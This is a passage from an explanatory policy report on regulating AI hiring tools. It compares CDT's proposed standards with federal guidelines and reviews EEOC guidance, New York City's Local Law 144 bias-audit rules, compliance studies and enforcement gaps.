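| Question | The Standards | Uniform Guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must an employer show that a test is valid? | Before use, for every position | When the test has an adverse impact | Tests are presumptively job-related |
| Is a correlation with performance enough? | Only with an explanation | It can be, with safeguards | The employer need only show that the test rationally serves a valid business purpose |
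| Who looks for a less discriminatory alternative? | The auditor, before use and every year | The employer, as part of a validity study | The person challenging the test |

The Standards would require a yearly audit for each position, which they define as a job at a particular employer, so a vendor that sold one test to 300 employers for two jobs each would need 600 audits a year. The Guidelines let employers rely on a study from elsewhere if the jobs are similar enough and the study meets other conditions. The Standards contain no such provision, though an auditor could presumably reuse some evidence. The enforcement agency would also have to license auditors and review every automated tool for every position, and the Standards don't explain who would pay for this.

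The Standards reduce the burden on small employers. A vendor that runs a test for a small employer has to provide the notices, and employers with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent workers can keep simpler records of a test's impact and validity.

A paid day of trial work might measure billing skills better than the game and create fewer barriers, but it would cost many times as much. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, an employer can reject it for that reason. The Standards require the least discriminatory valid method and don't mention cost as a reason to choose another. They also don't explain how to choose when a method helps one group and hurts another. For example, replacing the game with a phone interview would help many blind applicants but create a barrier for deaf ones.

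High costs could also push employers toward informal interviews, which the Standards don't regulate. That could leave some applicants worse off, because the field experiments that found strong bias against disabled applicants studied human employers. Still, a company that uses one test to reject thousands of people should be able to show that the test works. Letting employers with similar jobs share audits would keep that requirement at a lower cost.

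### Have lawmakers adopted any of this?

Scherer described the Standards as modular, so a legislature could, for example, adopt the notice without preclearance. By October 2023 some bills contained similar ideas. In *Employment Law Issues with Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to Oregon lawyers, Scherer (2023) described the No Robot Bosses Act, which Senator Bob Casey and three colleagues had introduced that July. It would have required employers to tell candidates which traits a tool measures, how it measures them and how they relate to the job, as well as to test for discrimination and let candidates appeal.

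The notice closely matches the one in the Standards. But Scherer did not say that the senators had drawn on them, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that they did. Congress did not pass the bill. Scherer also listed proposals in Washington, D.C., Massachusetts, Vermont, New York and New Jersey, none of which appeared close to passage. He did not credit the Standards for any of them.

Employers also had a less demanding model from BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation programs. It had published voluntary principles and a system for certifying compliance. According to Scherer, these focused more on technical audits than on fairness or informing candidates.

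Congress had still not fully addressed automated employment decisions by September 2026. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when Scherer testified, wrote in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that until Congress did more, traditional civil rights law remained one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for these decisions. She argued that the legal test for any screening tool should be whether it measures what the job requires, which is also the central test in the Standards.

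Federal policy has since moved away from the Standards on validation, but not on every point. When OPM removed the Uniform Guidelines from its rules, it kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be based on sound job analysis. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the Justice Department's opinion did not give employers permission to stop monitoring their tests statistically.

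The Guidelines' uncertain future also affects the Standards, which use the Guidelines' list of documents to define what records an employer must keep. The Standards cite the Labor Department's copy of the Guidelines, so the EEOC's planned rescission would not by itself remove the list. A legislature adopting the Standards now would still do better to write the list into its own law.

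## What did CDT ask of the EEOC and New York City, and what did it get?

CDT also pressed two agencies that could act without new laws. The EEOC already enforced the ADA, and New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to write rules for Local Law 144, the city's 2021 law on automated hiring tools.

### The EEOC's guidance and its removal

In 2020 CDT asked the EEOC to issue guidance on hiring tools and disability, and to open investigations on its own initiative. The agency published guidance on hiring software and the ADA in May 2022, advising employers to choose tools that measure only abilities "truly necessary for the job," and that do so directly instead of through traits that correlate with them. Scherer praised the guidance when he testified before the commission on January 31, 2023. But the EEOC listed this advice under "promising practices," so employers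 did not have to follow it, though an employer that ignored it might still violate the ADA.

CDT's request for investigations is harder to connect to any result. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's law, the first case of algorithmic hiring bias was one the EEOC settled in 2023. That case concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, so it did not address how the ADA applies to games or video interviews.

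At the hearing, Scherer asked the commission to turn its advice about necessary abilities into a rule it would enforce. He argued that the law already required this and cited *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision holding that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract." He also asked for guidance, and regulations if feasible, on how to analyze a test's impact and validity under the ADA.

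That would have filled a gap, because the Uniform Guidelines exclude disability and employers had no equivalent method for it. In May 2023 the EEOC published a document on assessing hiring software for adverse impact, but it covered Title VII, not the ADA.

The EEOC has since removed both documents from its website. It took down the Title VII document on January 27, 2025, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) attributes the removals to President Trump's executive orders, which required agencies to review policies made under President Biden's AI order. In late January, Trump also fired Charlotte Burrows and Jocelyn Samuels, the EEOC's chair and vice chair at the time of the hearing, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

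The EEOC removed the ADA guidance too, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency also eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists, whose work is critical to proving unintentional discrimination by hiring software. The National Law Review found little left on the EEOC's AI page besides broken links and a YouTube video.

The ADA's duties on accommodations, screen-out criteria and medical examinations still bind employers. Scherer based his argument on the statute, so removing the guidance doesn't weaken his reading of it. But applicants and employers no longer have the EEOC's explanation of how these duties apply to software. An applicant can still file a charge with the EEOC and later sue, but will probably have to do more to explain what went wrong.

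### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 on November 10, 2021, and DCWP began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from using a covered tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

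A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500 each. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which employers also compare with 0.80 under the four-fifths rule. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. Auditors make the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

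Many tools score candidates without selecting any. For these, the auditor finds the median score and calculates what share of each group scored above it. DCWP had first proposed comparing average scores, which would have made the ratio depend on the scale. A 10-point gap gives a ratio of 0.89 if the averages are 80 and 90, but 0.67 if they are 20 and 30.

The median avoids that problem but can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men.

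Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although it might face a claim under antidiscrimination law.

Two days after the council's vote, Scherer and Ridhi Shetty of CDT called the bill "once-promising but deeply flawed." Among its objections, CDT correctly noted that audits would cover race and sex but not disability or age. Adding disability to the calculation would not have helped much, though, because a ratio for all disabled applicants can hide the fact that every blind applicant was excluded. The final rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and most individual disabilities would fall below that threshold in most applicant pools.

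The notice may be more useful to disabled applicants than the audit, because it must include instructions for requesting an accommodation or another selection process. But the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states in its rules that employers don't have to provide another process, and it refers only to accommodations available "under other laws." In a comment on the first draft, published on the department's page of public responses, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), Mike Fetzer asked why employers should have to explain how to request an alternative that they could refuse.

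### CDT's fight over the rules

DCWP published draft rules in September 2022, revised them that December and adopted the final version in April 2023. CDT commented on both drafts.

CDT's main concern was which tools New York City's rules would cover. The city's law applies to software that "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the first draft of the rules, a tool met this test only if the employer relied on its output alone, gave it more weight than any other factor, or used it to overrule or modify conclusions reached in other ways.

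CDT's October 2022 comments pointed out that a tool with 40% of the weight in a decision could avoid an audit, while one with 15% could require one. If an employer gave 40% to a video interview score, 40% to a manager's opinion and 20% to references, no audit would be necessary because the software would not outweigh the manager. But a tool counting for 15% would need an audit if seven other factors shared the remaining 85% equally, because it would outweigh each of them. CDT wanted the rules to cover any output that was "an important or significant factor," or else leave the phrase undefined.

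CDT's alternative would have covered more tools, but employers would have had to guess what counts as significant. DCWP's version is more precise, but usually only the employer knows the weights, and it has a reason to set or describe them in a way that avoids an audit.

The December draft narrowed the definition further by deleting the words "or modify." A tool no longer meets the definition just because its score leads a recruiter to lower a candidate's rating without reversing the recruiter's conclusion. Shetty and Scherer warned in CDT's January 2023 comments that employers could describe a tool's outputs as recommendations even if staff approved them automatically. The December draft also made clearer that the rules exclude software that targets job advertisements, because people who see or miss an advertisement have not yet applied.

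CDT also objected to letting employers give notice on a careers page, which leaves applicants to find it themselves. The rules did not require that page to be accessible to disabled people. They also did not define the "qualifications and characteristics" that an employer must disclose, so an employer could write "communication skills" without mentioning eye contact.

In January, CDT raised a new problem with the revised draft, which let an employer rely on an audit that combined results from several companies, provided the employer had contributed its own data or had never used the tool. Suppose a small firm's tool selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.5. A larger firm using the same tool selects 500 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men. Together they select 520 of 1,100 women and 540 of 1,100 men, so both firms can post a ratio of 0.96.

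CDT proposed using other companies' data only when an employer had too little of its own, and reporting the two sets separately. This would still have let small employers benefit from pooling, since their own results may be too few to mean much. DCWP didn't adopt the proposal, and its guidance allows companies to pool data even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's sample audit because it appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

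| CDT's request | Final rules, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cover tools that are an important or significant factor | No; the December definition stayed |
| Bar auditors with financial, personal or other conflicts | Partly; they bar employment ties, financial interests and past involvement with the tool |
| Make auditors certify that they have reported every result | No |
| Give notice through several channels | No; a careers page is enough |
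| Affirm the duty to provide accommodations | No; they refer to "other laws" |
| Report other employers' data separately | No |
| Report the number of applicants | Yes, for each group |

The final rules also appear to address CDT's complaint that employers could withhold details about data until someone asked. The December draft let employers either post the type and source of the data and how long they keep it, or provide this information on request. The final version replaced "or" with "and," so employers apparently must do both, though not necessarily before using the tool.

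CDT's influence is hard to measure. In January it said the revised draft reflected some of its recommendations, including stronger auditor independence, audits of combined race and sex groups, and disclosure of the source of audit data. CDT had asked for independent auditors, but six days before it filed its comments, Fetzer had already pointed out that the draft seemed to let vendors and employers audit themselves. CDT's October comments did not ask for the other two changes, and combined groups already appeared in the first draft's sample tables. DCWP credited the changes to comments in general, from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups.

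### What employers wanted

Other commenters thought the rules went too far. Fetzer said the definition could include tools that few people would call artificial intelligence, and suggested deleting "data analytics" and "statistical modelling." NYU Langone Health wanted an exemption for health care. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and said waiting ten business days after giving notice would prolong staff shortages.

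DCWP could not remove the ten-day period because it is part of the law. But in June 2023 it issued guidance confirming that an employer could post one general notice on its careers page, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for jobs advertised later. This largely solves the hospital's problem, but it depends on the website notice that CDT opposed. Emailing each applicant would give them more information, but could add two weeks to every application unless the notice appeared in the job posting.

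DCWP's final rules didn't favor employers in every respect, since they broadened the technical definition of a covered tool by dropping a requirement that its developers had refined it with certain testing methods. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the public comments which found that industry lobbying shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the law's lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age.

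### How many employers complied?

*Null Compliance* reports that in late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York.

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have emailed their notices to applicants. The students didn't apply, so they couldn't see those emails. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates. When the researchers contacted the companies, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Since employers decide for themselves how much weight a tool carries, outsiders can't tell which are right. CDT had warned about this discretion,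 though the study can't show how many employers used it to avoid an audit.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. That could mean the tools treated most groups similarly, but employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them. An employer fined the maximum for one violation a day would pay $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chosen not to post it.

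Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published through early November 2024 and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. Two of the six authors work for the ACLU, which helped write the Standards. The studies counted different things, so this result is not directly comparable to the earlier one, though it looks much worse. The city's sample audit contains 23 ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 would put it in the 53%.

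Missing data may matter more than the ratios. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and sometimes for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if, for each ratio, all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. They acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

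Readers could learn almost nothing about real hiring from some audits. The rules permit test data when an employer has too few real results, and at least one auditor used scores from a random number generator. If auditors struggle to get data on race and sex, which employers routinely collect, they would have even more trouble getting data on disability.

### Enforcement

DCWP never had much capacity to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. She described an "education-first approach" and said DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints.

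The New York State Comptroller's office examined DCWP's work from July 2023 through June 2025 and published a critical audit that December. The office made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. So the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

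DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as auditor independence, data and public posting. The gap suggests that DCWP's reviews were superficial, although the potential violations were not legal findings. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

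DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it had to rely mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer complaint instructions, better staff training and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts Local Law 144 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings broadly matches DLA Piper's.

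Even disabled applicants who realize that a tool treated them unfairly may complain to the wrong agency. DCWP handles complaints about missing audits and notices but refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Enforcement actions had been rare during the period the Comptroller examined. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) advised employers not to assume this made them safe, because enforcement could tighten quickly if DCWP carried out the recommendations. The paper still describes the law as requiring annual audits, public summaries and notices.

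The council has meanwhile ordered more research through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. The study must include employees' feedback on using the tools at work, but the law doesn't mention disability or require the city to seek feedback from applicants whom a tool rejected.
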